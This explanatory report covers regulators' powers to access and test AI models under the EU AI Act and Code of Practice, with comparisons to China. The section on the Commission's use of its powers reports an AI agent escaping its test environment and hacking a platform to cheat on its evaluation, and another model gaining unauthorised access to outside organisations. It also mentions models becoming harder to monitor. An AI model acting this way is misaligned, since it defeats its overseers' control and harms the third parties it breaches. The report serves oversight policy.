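2. The AI Office discusses the findings with the developer and requests its internal test results. The developer replies that the model refuses such tasks.
3. After consulting the Board, the Commission decides to examine the model. Because it is investigating a systemic risk, it does not have to show that the developer's reply was insufficient. It gives the developer 20 days to provide access to the weights on the developer's own servers, tools for fine-tuning, and enough capacity for several hundred test runs. It also tells the developer to stop logging what the testers do.
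4. The Commission appoints two panel members to run the tests. The developer objects that one of them worked for a competitor eight months earlier. The Commission considers the contract and chooses someone else.
5. The developer offers only its public API, with all filters on. The testers cannot tell whether the model is unable to plan an attack or merely refusing, so they cannot do what the Commission asked of them.
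6. The Commission opens proceedings and sends the developer its preliminary findings. The developer has at least 21 days to respond, in no more than 50 pages plus supporting evidence.
7. The Commission concludes that the developer deliberately withheld access. The largest fine it can impose is 3% of €20 billion, or €600 million.

The €600 million is the maximum fine. When setting the amount, the Commission must consider how serious the refusal was and how long it lasted, along with any commitments the developer made under Article 93 or the Code of Practice, a voluntary set of rules for following the Act. The EU's Court of Justice could cancel, reduce or increase the fine. For a developer with a turnover of €200 million, 3% would be only €6 million, so the maximum would be €15 million.

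The Commission has five years from the end of the conduct to fine the developer. Each request for information or access restarts the five years, up to a total of ten, and time spent in court does not count towards the limit.

Even a fine of €600 million would not give the testers access. Unlike a car maker, an AI developer needs no approval before releasing its product, so it could keep selling the model throughout this case unless the Commission restricted it. The refusal might count as initial evidence that the developer had broken the Act, but the Commission would still have to show an urgent risk of serious damage to order interim measures. The researchers' findings would probably be its best evidence of that risk.

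### How the Commission has used its powers

The AI Office sent its first formal information requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's Executive Vice-President responsible for technology, confirmed that the Commission was using its new powers for the first time, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The questions concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

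The Commission sent the requests to dozens of companies, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026). It did not name them. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), Virkkunen said the Commission had not written to every developer because it had already been in close contact with some.

Two incidents in the summer were the first real test of the rules. An OpenAI agent escaped from its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on its own evaluation. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office decided that the documents the two companies had volunteered were insufficient and sent them formal requests for information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI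 and Anthropic* (2026), which cites Euronews. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) notes that lawyers disputed whether the Act covered the incidents at all.

In November, according to Uuk's newsletter, the Commission asked both companies for further information, including how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed afterwards. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. The scientific panel had discussed loss of control and monitoring at a special meeting on 9 October. If the companies' answers were still inadequate, the AI Office would have grounds to examine their models for compliance.

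The Commission does not appear to have taken that step by early December 2026. It had announced no evaluation under Article 92 and no fine. In an open letter that Uuk summarised in November, several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to follow information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and the removal of models from the market. They also asked the EU to build the capacity to check developers' claims, such as those about test results, because many of the strictest duties relied on companies' own declarations.

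Four months without an evaluation does not prove that the Commission is reluctant to use the power. When it began enforcing the Digital Services Act, an EU law on online platforms, it opened formal proceedings against X within months but imposed no fines in the first year, according to Christoph. The proceedings still prompted platforms to take the law more seriously. But the AI Office has fewer people than the team that enforced the platform law, and arguably a harder technical task.

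*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit responsible for using these powers had 36 staff just before they took effect. Pour Demain, a policy organisation, found the projected staffing and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Outside experts can supply some of the missing skills, and the AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing. But Commission staff still have to decide what to test, draft a precise request for access and judge whether the developer has complied. Examining a single company with the same level of access as its employees could occupy much of the team.

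The AI Office has begun planning for such examinations. On 27 November 2026, it invited proposals, in the European Commission's *Call for participants*, for a January 2027 workshop on "embedded evaluations". These give independent evaluators employee-like access to a developer's internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. The AI Office asked how long this access should last, who should resolve disputes about its scope, and when a developer should be able to delay or redact the results. Hungary has gone further by proposing to place EU safety teams inside the leading companies.

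Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, agrees that access is necessary but thinks it doesn't cover important decisions. Developers still partly define what "safe" means, which test counts as conclusive and when they have tested enough. An evaluator could see all of a company's results without learning why it chose those tests or stopped when it did. Martino Lena proposes a public classification of these choices that would make developers disclose them without dictating what to choose. The AI Office could ask about such decisions in an information request, and staff access would let it check the answers.

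### Access to Claude Mythos

The EU negotiated access to one highly restricted model in 2026. Anthropic had limited its Claude Mythos models to approved organisations because of concerns about their hacking abilities. On 10 September the Commission announced that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had gained access to Mythos 5. ENISA was already testing the model, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). It was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

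BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the talks with Anthropic lasted five months. They began in about April, when the Commission could not yet compel access, and ended almost six weeks after it gained that power. The new power may have strengthened the EU's position, but there is no public evidence that it changed Anthropic's decision. ENISA's tests are separate from an Article 92 evaluation, which the AI Office would run or commission under the access terms of the Implementing Regulation.

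Britain's AISI, which relied on Anthropic's consent, had results for the earlier Mythos Preview by May. If the Commission's powers had applied in April, it could have set Anthropic a deadline instead of negotiating until September.

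## National regulators' access to the data and source code of high-risk AI systems

National regulators supervise most products that companies build on general-purpose models. The AI Act's most detailed product rules apply to high-risk AI systems, which are either AI products for a listed sensitive use, such as hiring, or safety parts of a regulated product, such as a medical device. Each EU country must appoint at least one market surveillance authority, a regulator that checks products already on the market. Article 74 gives these regulators access to a high-risk system's documents and data, but lets them see its source code only as a last resort.

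Under the European Commission's text of Article 74, financial supervisors normally oversee AI that banks use in their financial services. Data protection authorities, or similarly independent bodies, oversee AI used in policing, border control and the courts. Each country chooses its own regulator for hiring tools.

### Access to documents and data

A regulator may demand full access to a high-risk system's documentation and to its training, validation and testing data. It does not have to suspect a violation, but it may ask only for what its tasks require. Under the AI Act's definitions, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a system learns from training data, its developer uses validation data to tune the learning process, and testing data provides an independent check before sale.

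The developer may provide this access remotely, for example through an API. Under Article 74, regulators use the API to get the documents and data, whereas the Commission's power over general-purpose models expressly covers API access to the model itself.

National regulators also have the powers in Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, the EU's general law on checking products. According to the law firm CMS, the AI Act extends this law to AI systems. A regulator can inspect a company without warning, enter its business premises and demand access to a product's embedded software when it needs this to judge compliance. It can also obtain samples under a false identity and reverse-engineer them. If it finds a violation, it can order the company to correct the product or have the product withdrawn from sale.

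Article 74 lets regulators carry out inspections and obtain samples remotely. For software sold by subscription, a regulator could presumably open an account under an assumed name and test the product as a customer, without warning the developer.

### When a regulator may demand source code

A regulator that wants source code must give its reasons and meet two conditions. It must need the code to judge whether the system meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as those on data quality, accuracy and human oversight. It must also have exhausted the tests and audits it can carry out with the developer's data and documents, or show that these have proved insufficient. A regulator can therefore meet the second condition, often called an exhaustion test, without completing every check if it can explain why the available checks cannot answer its question.

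The consequences of refusing access depend partly on national law, because the Act leaves each country to set penalties for violations. However, the Act caps fines for giving a regulator incorrect, incomplete or misleading information at €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company.

### An example: a hiring tool suspected of bias

Suppose a company starts selling a hiring tool in January 2028. The tool scores job applicants and passes the best 20% to a recruiter. Some rejected applicants complain to the national regulator that the tool marks women down.

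The regulator starts with the documents and data. According to the documentation, the tool ignores an applicant's sex. But the testing data, which includes the tool's scores, shows that 24% of men and 15% of women reached the recruiter. The gap is grounds for suspicion, but the men in the sample may have had more relevant experience.

The regulator then opens a customer account and submits 1,000 pairs of invented applications that are identical except for the applicant's first name. Applications with male and female names receive the same scores. The regulator then submits pairs that differ only in an 18-month career break, and the applications with a break score nine points lower on average. If women in the sample took more career breaks, these lower scores could explain much of the gap.

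The regulator now knows that the tool deducts points for career breaks, but not why. An engineer may have written a rule to do this, or the model may have learned it from past hiring decisions. The developer denies that there is such a rule. More test applications would not settle the matter, because the scores could look the same either way. The training data shows that past recruiters disliked career breaks, but an engineer could still have added a rule.

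At this point the regulator can request the programs that prepare each application and calculate its final score. It lists the checks it has made and explains why they were insufficient and why the cause matters. A written rule would mean that the documentation was incomplete, while a learned penalty would suggest that the developer had not properly checked its training data for bias.

The developer's best reply is that the regulator can already judge whether the tool complies without knowing what causes the penalty. The Act grants access to the code only if it is necessary for that judgement, not merely useful. If the regulator gets access and finds no rule in the code that imposes the penalty, the penalty probably comes from the model's weights. The regulator would then need to know whether its right to "source code" includes the weights.

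### Whether source code includes the weights

Annex VII of the Act covers the certification of some high-risk systems before sale by notified bodies, which are often private companies. If other reasonable checks have failed, a notified body can obtain access to the trained model and its relevant parameters, which include the weights. Article 74, by contrast, mentions only source code. A court would normally assume that legislators who used different terms in the same law meant different things.

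The 2026 amendments to the Act also suggest that national regulators cannot demand access to a whole AI system. The amendments allow the AI Office, which supervises some AI products directly, to order a company to provide access to its AI systems and explain them. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 75a* shows that this power comes "in addition to" those of a market surveillance authority. The AI Office would hardly have needed the extra power if national regulators could already demand access to the whole system.

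A regulator could argue that "source code" must include a model's weights because it cannot judge a trained model from its training programs alone. This is a reasonable argument about the law's purpose, but it stretches the ordinary meaning of "source code". The narrower reading, which excludes the weights, is more likely to succeed.

Whether national regulators can demand a model's weights matters most for products that no outside certifier examines. According to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), biometric systems are currently the only listed sensitive use for which these certifiers, called notified bodies, can be designated. The developer of a hiring tool therefore assesses its own product. If regulators cannot demand the weights, no outsider has a clear right to examine the model inside the tool.

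Regulators may also be able to obtain some models under Regulation 2019/1020. Its right to embedded software could plausibly cover the weights of a model installed in a medical scanner, but it is a weaker basis for demanding a model that runs on the developer's own servers. A regulator that bought a subscription to such a model could query it but not see its weights.

### Trade secrets and the risk of delay

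The main argument for the exhaustion test is that it protects trade secrets. A competitor that obtained a company's code could copy years of work, and every regulator that holds the code is another possible source of a leak. The EU has 27 member states, some with several regulators. Article 78 requires regulators to keep such information confidential, but a leak cannot be undone. Having to try other checks first may also do little to hinder regulators, since a trained model's behaviour usually reveals more than its code.

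The main argument against the test is that it may delay the detection of harm. Each check takes time, and a developer can argue that the regulator should have tried another. Meanwhile, the hiring tool continues to reject applicants. The test also works poorly against dishonest developers, because the regulator must begin with data and documents that the developer supplied. If the developer has removed incriminating records, the checks may suggest that the product complies, and the regulator would struggle to argue that the checks were insufficient.

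EU vehicle law lets authorities see car makers' software without trying other checks first, even though car makers, like AI providers, have trade secrets. The EU has therefore not always treated such early access as an unacceptable risk.

Road tests revealed Volkswagen's excess diesel emissions before outsiders had read its code. Similarly, a regulator that finds bias through testing can order a correction without proving the cause. When faults appear in ordinary use, requiring regulators to exhaust other checks before seeing source code probably delays explaining the faults more than detecting them.

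The delay is more serious when software contains a rare trigger. A hiring tool might reject everyone who had worked for one company, and a regulator could run thousands of tests without including that employer. The regulator could argue that testing is insufficient for finding such a rule, but it would first need reason to suspect that one existed.

### How the Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules

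Regulators cannot yet apply the exhaustion test. The Digital Omnibus, which amended the AI Act, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. It left Article 74 and Annex VII unchanged but postponed the requirements that regulators would use these powers to enforce.

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
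| Listed sensitive uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Regulated products and their safety parts | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Article 74 has applied since 2 August 2026, but a regulator may demand source code only to check compliance with the high-risk requirements, so this power has little practical use until those requirements apply. The European Parliament and Council said the requirements were delayed mainly because technical standards were late and countries had been slow to set up their authorities.

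Many older products will remain outside the rules after these dates because, under Article 111, a high-risk system already on the market when the requirements began to apply comes under them only if its design changes significantly. This exemption also covers new copies of the same system. If the company in the example had launched its hiring tool in November 2027 instead of January 2028, the regulator could not have used Article 74 to examine it. Article 111 does not specify whether retraining a model on new data counts as a significant design change, which leaves the status of frequently retrained systems unclear. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

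The Omnibus also moved machinery to the list of products, such as cars, that are covered mainly by their own sector's safety laws. The Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI to the machinery law by August 2028, but Article 74 will not apply to machinery.

### When the AI Office takes over from national regulators

The Omnibus made larger changes to Article 75, which divides the work between national regulators and the AI Office. The European Commission's *Article 75* gives the AI Office sole responsibility for AI products built on a general-purpose model from the same company or corporate group. The AI Office would supervise OpenAI if it sold a hiring tool built on its own model, but a national regulator would supervise a start-up that sold a similar tool built on OpenAI's model. National regulators would also supervise the employers that used either tool.

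There are exceptions for AI in regulated products, critical infrastructure, policing, border control, finance and the courts. The AI Office also supervises AI that forms part of a very large online platform or search engine, and no such exceptions apply there. This includes ChatGPT, which the Commission has designated a very large online search engine, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

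For the products it supervises, the AI Office has all the powers of a national regulator and several more. It can make a "simple request" for data or source code, which a company may decline, though the company can be fined for a misleading answer. The AI Office can also make the request compulsory by formal decision, appoint outside experts, and search business premises in the EU, with police help if necessary. Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers* compares the search powers in an earlier draft to those in competition law.

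The AI Office can impose daily payments of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover on a company that defies a compulsory request. For a company with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion, the limit would be about €2.7 million a day. These payments would add up for as long as the company refused, whereas the Act's rules on general-purpose models expressly provide only for fines.

National regulators can ask the AI Office for help in two situations. If a regulator suspects a company that the AI Office supervises, it can ask the AI Office to investigate and must receive an answer within four months. If it is examining, for example, a start-up's hiring tool and cannot get essential information about the general-purpose model underneath, the AI Office can enforce access to that information. The AI Office must then pass on whatever it considers relevant within 30 days. This procedure gives the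 regulator information, but no right to test the underlying model.

### The role of equality and human rights bodies

Article 77 of the EU AI Act allows public bodies that enforce fundamental rights to obtain documents that companies must keep under the Act. A national equality body, for example, may understand discrimination in hiring better than a product regulator does. According to Digital Austria's *Artificial Intelligence*, a body qualifies only if it has supervisory or enforcement powers under national law, so a campaign group or university could not use this right.

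Since the Omnibus, these bodies send their requests to the market surveillance authority, which must obtain the documents from the company if necessary. This spares companies from answering several authorities separately, but how quickly an equality body gets documents now depends on another regulator. The bodies keep any right they have under other laws to question a company directly.

If documents are not enough to establish whether a system discriminates, a rights body can ask the market surveillance authority under Article 77 to organise technical tests. The authority must do so within a reasonable time and involve the body closely. In the hiring example, an equality body could suggest testing how the system treats career breaks, which a product regulator might not think of.

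Ireland's human rights and equality commission, in its *Letter to Department of Enterprise Tourism and Employment on EU Interpretative Note*, called for changes to EU guidance so that bodies like itself could obtain documents promptly and understand and use them. It also wanted market surveillance authorities to draw on these bodies' expertise when enforcing the AI Act.

### How ready the national authorities are

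EU countries had to appoint their regulators by 2 August 2025. A country with several regulators must also name one as its single point of contact for the public and the EU. Technology's Legal Edge's *Ready, set, regulate* (2025) found that seven of the 27 countries had named a contact point by September 2025. By spring 2026, the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* listed only eight, with Italy added. Three of the eight choices still needed final national approval.

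The number of countries that have chosen regulators may be higher. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, a study of preparations shortly before the deadline, found that some governments had chosen regulators but not yet put those choices into law. A regulator without legal status cannot demand a company's data. Denmark had still not designated its national supervisor on 6 August 2026, according to B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026). The Commission can take legal action against countries that miss the deadline.

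Much less is known about the regulators' technical staff. The Act requires each country to have enough permanent staff with a deep understanding of AI and data, but it sets no minimum number, and the Commission's list does not include staffing figures. Of the eight contact points, only Spain's is a specialist AI agency. The others include telecoms regulators, a consumer protection body, a data protection authority and an Irish government minister. Some of these may have capable engineers, but experience checking telecoms companies' compliance does little to prepare them for auditing a trained model.

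Countries can call on the EU's scientific panel for expertise, although they may have to pay for it. The AI Office is also short of staff. The Omnibus requires the EU to give it adequate resources but does not specify a number of staff.

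## Paid or appointed outside testers under the EU Code of Practice

EU regulators have few technical staff, so they benefit from tests that developers arrange with outsiders. A developer that signs the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice promises to bring in external evaluators before it releases a model with systemic risk. It also promises to give external evaluators free access after the release.

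### What legal weight the promises carry

Independent experts wrote the Code, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out ten commitments on safety and security. Signing is voluntary, and the law firm Paul, Weiss notes that the Code creates no binding obligations of its own. The binding duties, such as testing models and reducing systemic risks, come from the AI Act and apply whether or not a developer signs.

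Signing the Code still has legal consequences. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission and the AI Board have confirmed that following the Code is an adequate way to show compliance with the Act. A signatory that skips outside testing can no longer rely on the Code for this and has to convince the AI Office in some other way. The Commission must also consider a developer's commitments under the Code when it sets a fine. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

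Samwald and colleagues state that following the Code is not conclusive proof of compliance with the Act. The Commission could therefore find that a developer had followed the Code and still broken the Act.

The Code does not create a statutory right of access, so an evaluator cannot use it to demand access from a developer that refuses. The Commission can fine the developer only for breaking the Act. A signatory may withdraw at any time, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The AI Office will review the Code at least every two years, and signatories can decide whether to sign each new version.

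### Who has signed

As of September 2026, the European Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI. The others are IBM, Cohere, ServiceNow, WRITER, Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs, Pleias, LINAGORA, Bria AI, Almawave, Domyn, Fastweb, Dweve, Open Hippo and AI Studio Delta. Elon Musk's xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Kroet (2025) counted about 26 first signatories in August 2025.

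Meta refused to sign the Code, and the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai are not on the Commission's list of signatories. Developers may show compliance by other methods (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). But Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers, concludes from the AI Office's first information requests that the Office expects companies to have signed the Code or to meet the terms of its chapters another way. Meta may therefore have to explain why its own tests are enough, or hire outside testers anyway.

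The Safety and Security chapter covers only models with systemic risk, so it matters to only some of the signatories. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting said they had assumed that 5 to 15 developers would have such models. The Act presumes systemic risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the experts warned that hundreds of models could pass that threshold within a few years. If the threshold stays the same, many more developers may compete for the same small pool of testers.

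### When a developer needs outside testers before release

A signatory must carry out a full risk assessment before it puts a model on the market. Appendix 3.5 of the Code makes outside testing part of this assessment, and the duty applies separately to each systemic risk. Every signatory must consider at least four:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks;
- loss of human control over the model;
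- large-scale cyberattacks;
- manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers.

One evaluator may not have the expertise for all four. The developer must also repeat the assessment if later events, such as further training or new tools, seriously weaken its case that the model is safe. It can reuse any parts of the assessment that are still valid.

A developer can skip outside testing for a particular risk if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an older reference model. The new model must score no higher on tests of general ability and the relevant dangerous skill, apart from small gains that add no material risk. The developer must also not know of any other difference that would materially increase the risk. A smaller version of an existing model could qualify, but a company's most capable new model rarely would.

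The reference model may never have had an outside test. A developer can use any model released before 10 July 2025 as the reference, as long as it knows enough about that model and has no reasonable grounds to consider its risks unacceptable. This loophole is probably narrow, because few leading models released today would score as low as those of mid-2025.

A developer may also proceed without outside testers if it cannot find qualified ones. It must have searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model is safe enough to release. This prevents a shortage of testers from blocking every release. The Code does not address what happens when qualified testers are available but reject the developer's fee or secrecy terms, so a developer that made an unattractive offer might still claim that it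 had searched and failed.

None of these rules requires outside tests of a model that a company uses only internally and never puts on the market. The Code asks for lighter evaluations throughout a model's development, but the developer can run those itself.

### Who qualifies as an evaluator

Evaluators need significant expertise in the risk they are testing for, experience testing models, and secure ways to handle information. If they need confidential business information, they must agree to protect it.

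Outside testers must also be independent, which the Code defines as having no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer and reaching conclusions free from its control. The Code does not forbid developers from paying testers, so the difficulty is deciding when payment makes a tester dependent. A firm can afford to lose a developer that provides 2% of its income, but may not survive losing one that provides 60%.

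The AI Office is working on a scoring system for evaluators' qualifications and independence. Experts from 19 organisations discussed a proposal at a workshop on 15 July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Their suggestions included clearer criteria for financial and management independence. The AI Office published its views in October but said they might change as the field develops.

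### What evaluators should receive

Appendix 3.4 sets the same standard for outside evaluators as for the developer's own testing teams. They should receive:

- **Access.** Where appropriate, this includes the model's reasoning, its internal signals and a version with the fewest safeguards.
- **Information.** Evaluators may need the model's standing instructions, relevant training data and earlier test results.
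- **Time.** The Code gives at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and testing methods.
- **Computing power.** The budget must allow long tests, several tests at once and repeat runs.
- **Staff and engineering support.** Engineers should help find software bugs and refusals that make a model look less capable than it is. The developer may accept an evaluator's word that it has enough staff of its own.

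A developer that advertised for evaluators for 20 business days and then gave them 20 business days to test would need to start about eight weeks before release. The developer may not store or analyse the test questions or the model's answers without the evaluators' permission. This rule protects the tests, as does the Commission's power to order a developer to turn off logging.

The developer must report to the AI Office, normally by the day of release, on the access and resources it provided. It must also explain its choice of evaluator and attach any available report from that evaluator, as far as confidentiality agreements allow. If it used no outside evaluator, it must justify the exception. The public may see only a summary of the developer's report, so outsiders can struggle to tell whether an evaluation met the Code's terms.

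### Free access after release

After release, a signatory must give an "adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model on the market. The evaluators should also receive the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards and, where available, the reasoning of both versions. The exception for similarly safe models also applies.

The developer can provide access through an API, on its own premises, on hardware it supplies, or by publishing the weights. It chooses the evaluators but must publish its criteria for assessing applications. It can set stricter criteria for the model version with reduced safeguards than for the public version.

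Signatories also promise not to retaliate against these evaluators for their tests or published findings, for example by suing them or blocking their accounts. An evaluator loses this protection by deliberately disrupting the service, misusing confidential user data, endangering public safety or using the findings as a threat. The evaluator must also follow the developer's procedure for disclosing weaknesses. The developer can use that procedure to delay publication by more than 30 business days only in exceptional cases, such as when publication would materially increase the risk.

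The protection covers "independent external evaluators", so a researcher who tests a model through an ordinary customer account may fall outside it. It is also part of the rules on monitoring after release, and the Code sets no maximum delay on publication for tests before release.

### Levels of access

The Code defines "appropriate" as whatever is suitable and necessary to assess or reduce the risk. A developer may meet this standard by following "best practice" among developers or the "state of the art", or by doing something more innovative. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues tried to make these standards concrete. They separated three dimensions of access (the model, information about it, and time) and combined them into three levels, each including everything in the level below.

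| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Matching standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries, reasoning, reduced-safeguard versions, filters switched off | Standing instructions, topics in the training data, safeguards and their performance | At least 20 business days | Best practice |
| AL2 | Fine-tuning, control over how the model picks words, probabilities of its output words | Internal testing methods, detailed settings | At least 20 business days | State of the art |
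| AL3 | Full access to internal signals, and the ability to change them | Full internal test reports, detailed breakdown of training data | More than 20 business days | More innovative |

Moving from the first level to the second can greatly reduce the amount of testing needed. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving a short dangerous answer. A tester who can only ask the question repeatedly needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing that answer at least once. A tester who can see the probability of each output word could estimate the chance of that answer from far fewer attempts.

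Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for significant jumps in ability, and AL3 for larger jumps or when a release depends on the results. They consider AL2 already achievable for leading developers. They also argue that none of the three dimensions can fully replace the others. A complete description of the training data may not reveal a hidden trigger that shows up in the model's internal signals, and a tester with only a week may not have time to read the description.

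Charnock and colleagues read AL1 as the minimum under the Code, which may be too generous to developers. The Code requires evaluations of at least state-of-the-art quality and lists fine-tuning as one way to bring out a model's abilities. Testers must also match the skill of the attackers they are concerned about. If those attackers could fine-tune the model, an evaluator with only AL1 access could not meet that standard. Under the Code, evaluators may also need internal signals, although the taxonomy places full access to them beyond the state of the art. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that the Code is open to interpretation and that meeting "best practice" or the "state of the art" may not be enough to comply.

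### What developers have given evaluators

The access developers reported in 2025 often fell short of these terms. Anthropic gave Apollo Research and the UK's AISI less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5, which it released about two months after signing the Code. Charnock and colleagues found no leading developer that had given evaluators more than 20 business days. Evaluators could usually only query the model, although some also saw its reasoning. They often received little technical information and could not always verify it. In one case, METR had to rely on OpenAI's assurance that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results.

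Evaluators had deeper access in some tests of safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic gave AISI and CAISI several versions of their filters and details of known weaknesses. These findings are based on public information, so developers may have given some evaluators more access than the taxonomy lists.

Two examples from 2026 come closer to the Code's terms. METR had a version of GPT-5.6 Sol with reduced safeguards, and AISI had one of Claude Mythos 5.2. The Code mentions this kind of version.

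The METR evaluation was weaker on control over publication, because OpenAI had the right to approve METR's report. Under the Code, evaluators are meant to control the publication of their findings, but confidentiality agreements still apply. OpenAI's approval right did not change METR's conclusions, but a less established evaluator might have found it harder to resist pressure.

Developers' own statements are weaker evidence than these tests. Daws (2026), in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*, covered OpenAI's account of how its work fitted the Code, published just before the Commission's enforcement powers began. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found some form of accountability, such as outside oversight, in the safety policies of all twelve companies it compared. One of them, Meta, gave METR access to an internal model in 2026 without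 having signed the Code, so whether a company has signed is an imperfect guide to how open it is in practice.

### Whether developers should choose their own testers

Partnership on AI, a nonprofit, supported the requirement for outside evaluations while experts were drafting the Code. It argued that independent testers bring broader expertise and help the public trust that results are objective. Critics can accept both points and still object that the developer chooses the tester and often pays for the work. A tester that wants another contract has a reason to soften its conclusions, and a developer can avoid testers known for asking difficult questions. Volkswagen had neither chosen nor paid the team that produced the most damaging measurements of its cars.

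The Code reduces the problem by setting independence rules and requiring developers to explain their choice of evaluator to the AI Office. It does not let the AI Office choose the evaluator or approve one in advance. Publicly funded testers such as AISI do not charge developers a fee, but developers still decide whether to give them access.

Defenders of the Code can reply that the Commission may examine a model itself or appoint its own experts, so a developer that hires a lenient tester risks a second test that exposes the first. This deters developers only if the Commission is able and willing to use this power, which it apparently has not done yet. The experts who wrote the Safety and Security chapter wanted 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit, compared with the 36 enforcement staff it had that summer. In October, Uuk described criticism of the pace and resourcing of the Commission's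 enforcement.

Using the AI Office's scoring system for evaluators as a check could take fewer resources. The AI Office could give less weight to reports from evaluators that score poorly on independence, and reserve its own examinations for the models with the weakest outside tests.

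## China's checks before launch, and inspection powers in South Korea and the United Kingdom

Under the EU's Code of Practice, developers choose their own outside testers. China instead requires companies to undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms if they offer the public any AI service that could influence opinion. A South Korean ministry can investigate AI companies, but this power seems to cover records and premises rather than the model itself. Britain's AISI tests models with their developers' consent.

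### Which services China checks

China's main rules on chatbots and image generators took effect on 15 August 2023. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, issued them with six other government bodies. An unofficial English translation appears in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023).

Article 17 requires providers of services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to carry out a security assessment and file details of their algorithms under earlier rules on recommendation algorithms. The Measures do not define that phrase. It plausibly covers a chatbot that discusses the news with millions of people, but probably not a tool that removes the background from photographs.

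An earlier draft would have required every provider to apply to the CAC for a security assessment before offering a generative AI service to the public, according to the Library of Congress (2023). The final version requires the assessment only for services that could influence opinion or mobilise people.

Article 17 alone does not make clear how closely officials examine a model. According to the Library of Congress, a company applies to the CAC for the assessment, but in the translation in AGORA, the company carries it out. If the company does the assessment, officials would have only the company's own account of the model unless they also tested the model. Article 17 leaves the procedure to other state rules and does not mention weights, source code or a version of the model with reduced safeguards.

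The Measures cover services offered through an API as well as ordinary apps. They do not apply to companies, universities and other organizations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A company could therefore use a powerful model internally for months without an assessment under these rules. The EU Code's rules on outside testing leave a similar gap.

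### What the Chinese rules cover and leave out

The Measures mainly regulate what a service produces and how its provider handles data. Under Article 4, services must uphold "Core Socialist Values" and must not produce content that incites subversion or separatism, harms the nation's image, promotes terrorism or ethnic hatred, or spreads false and harmful information. Providers must also prevent discrimination, respect intellectual property and privacy, and take steps to make their services more accurate.

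Some of these rules overlap with concerns about dangerous abilities. For example, instructions for a terrorist attack would presumably count as prohibited content. But the Measures do not require anyone to find out whether a model could carry out a cyberattack, help build a biological weapon or escape its developer's control. The EU Code, by contrast, requires its signatories to consider all these risks for their most capable models.

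Checking for prohibited content also requires a different test from checking for dangerous abilities. A public service should pass a content check if its filter reliably blocks forbidden answers, even if the underlying model is a capable hacking tool for anyone who gets past its safeguards.

### Inspections in China after launch

Article 19 requires providers to cooperate when authorities inspect their services. They must explain the sources and types of their training data, how workers labelled it and how the algorithms work. They must also provide "necessary technical, data, and other supports and assistance".

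An inspector could use these powers to find the cause of a fault. If a chatbot repeatedly insulted an ethnic minority, the inspector could ask whether the insults came from the training data or from labellers who had marked such answers as acceptable. Article 8 requires providers to write clear labelling rules and spot-check the labels, so there should be records to examine.

The duty to provide technical assistance could extend to the model itself. An authority might argue that it needs a test account, or even access to the weights, to complete an inspection. Unlike the EU's Implementing Regulation, the Measures do not list what access may include, so companies cannot easily predict from the text what inspectors may demand.

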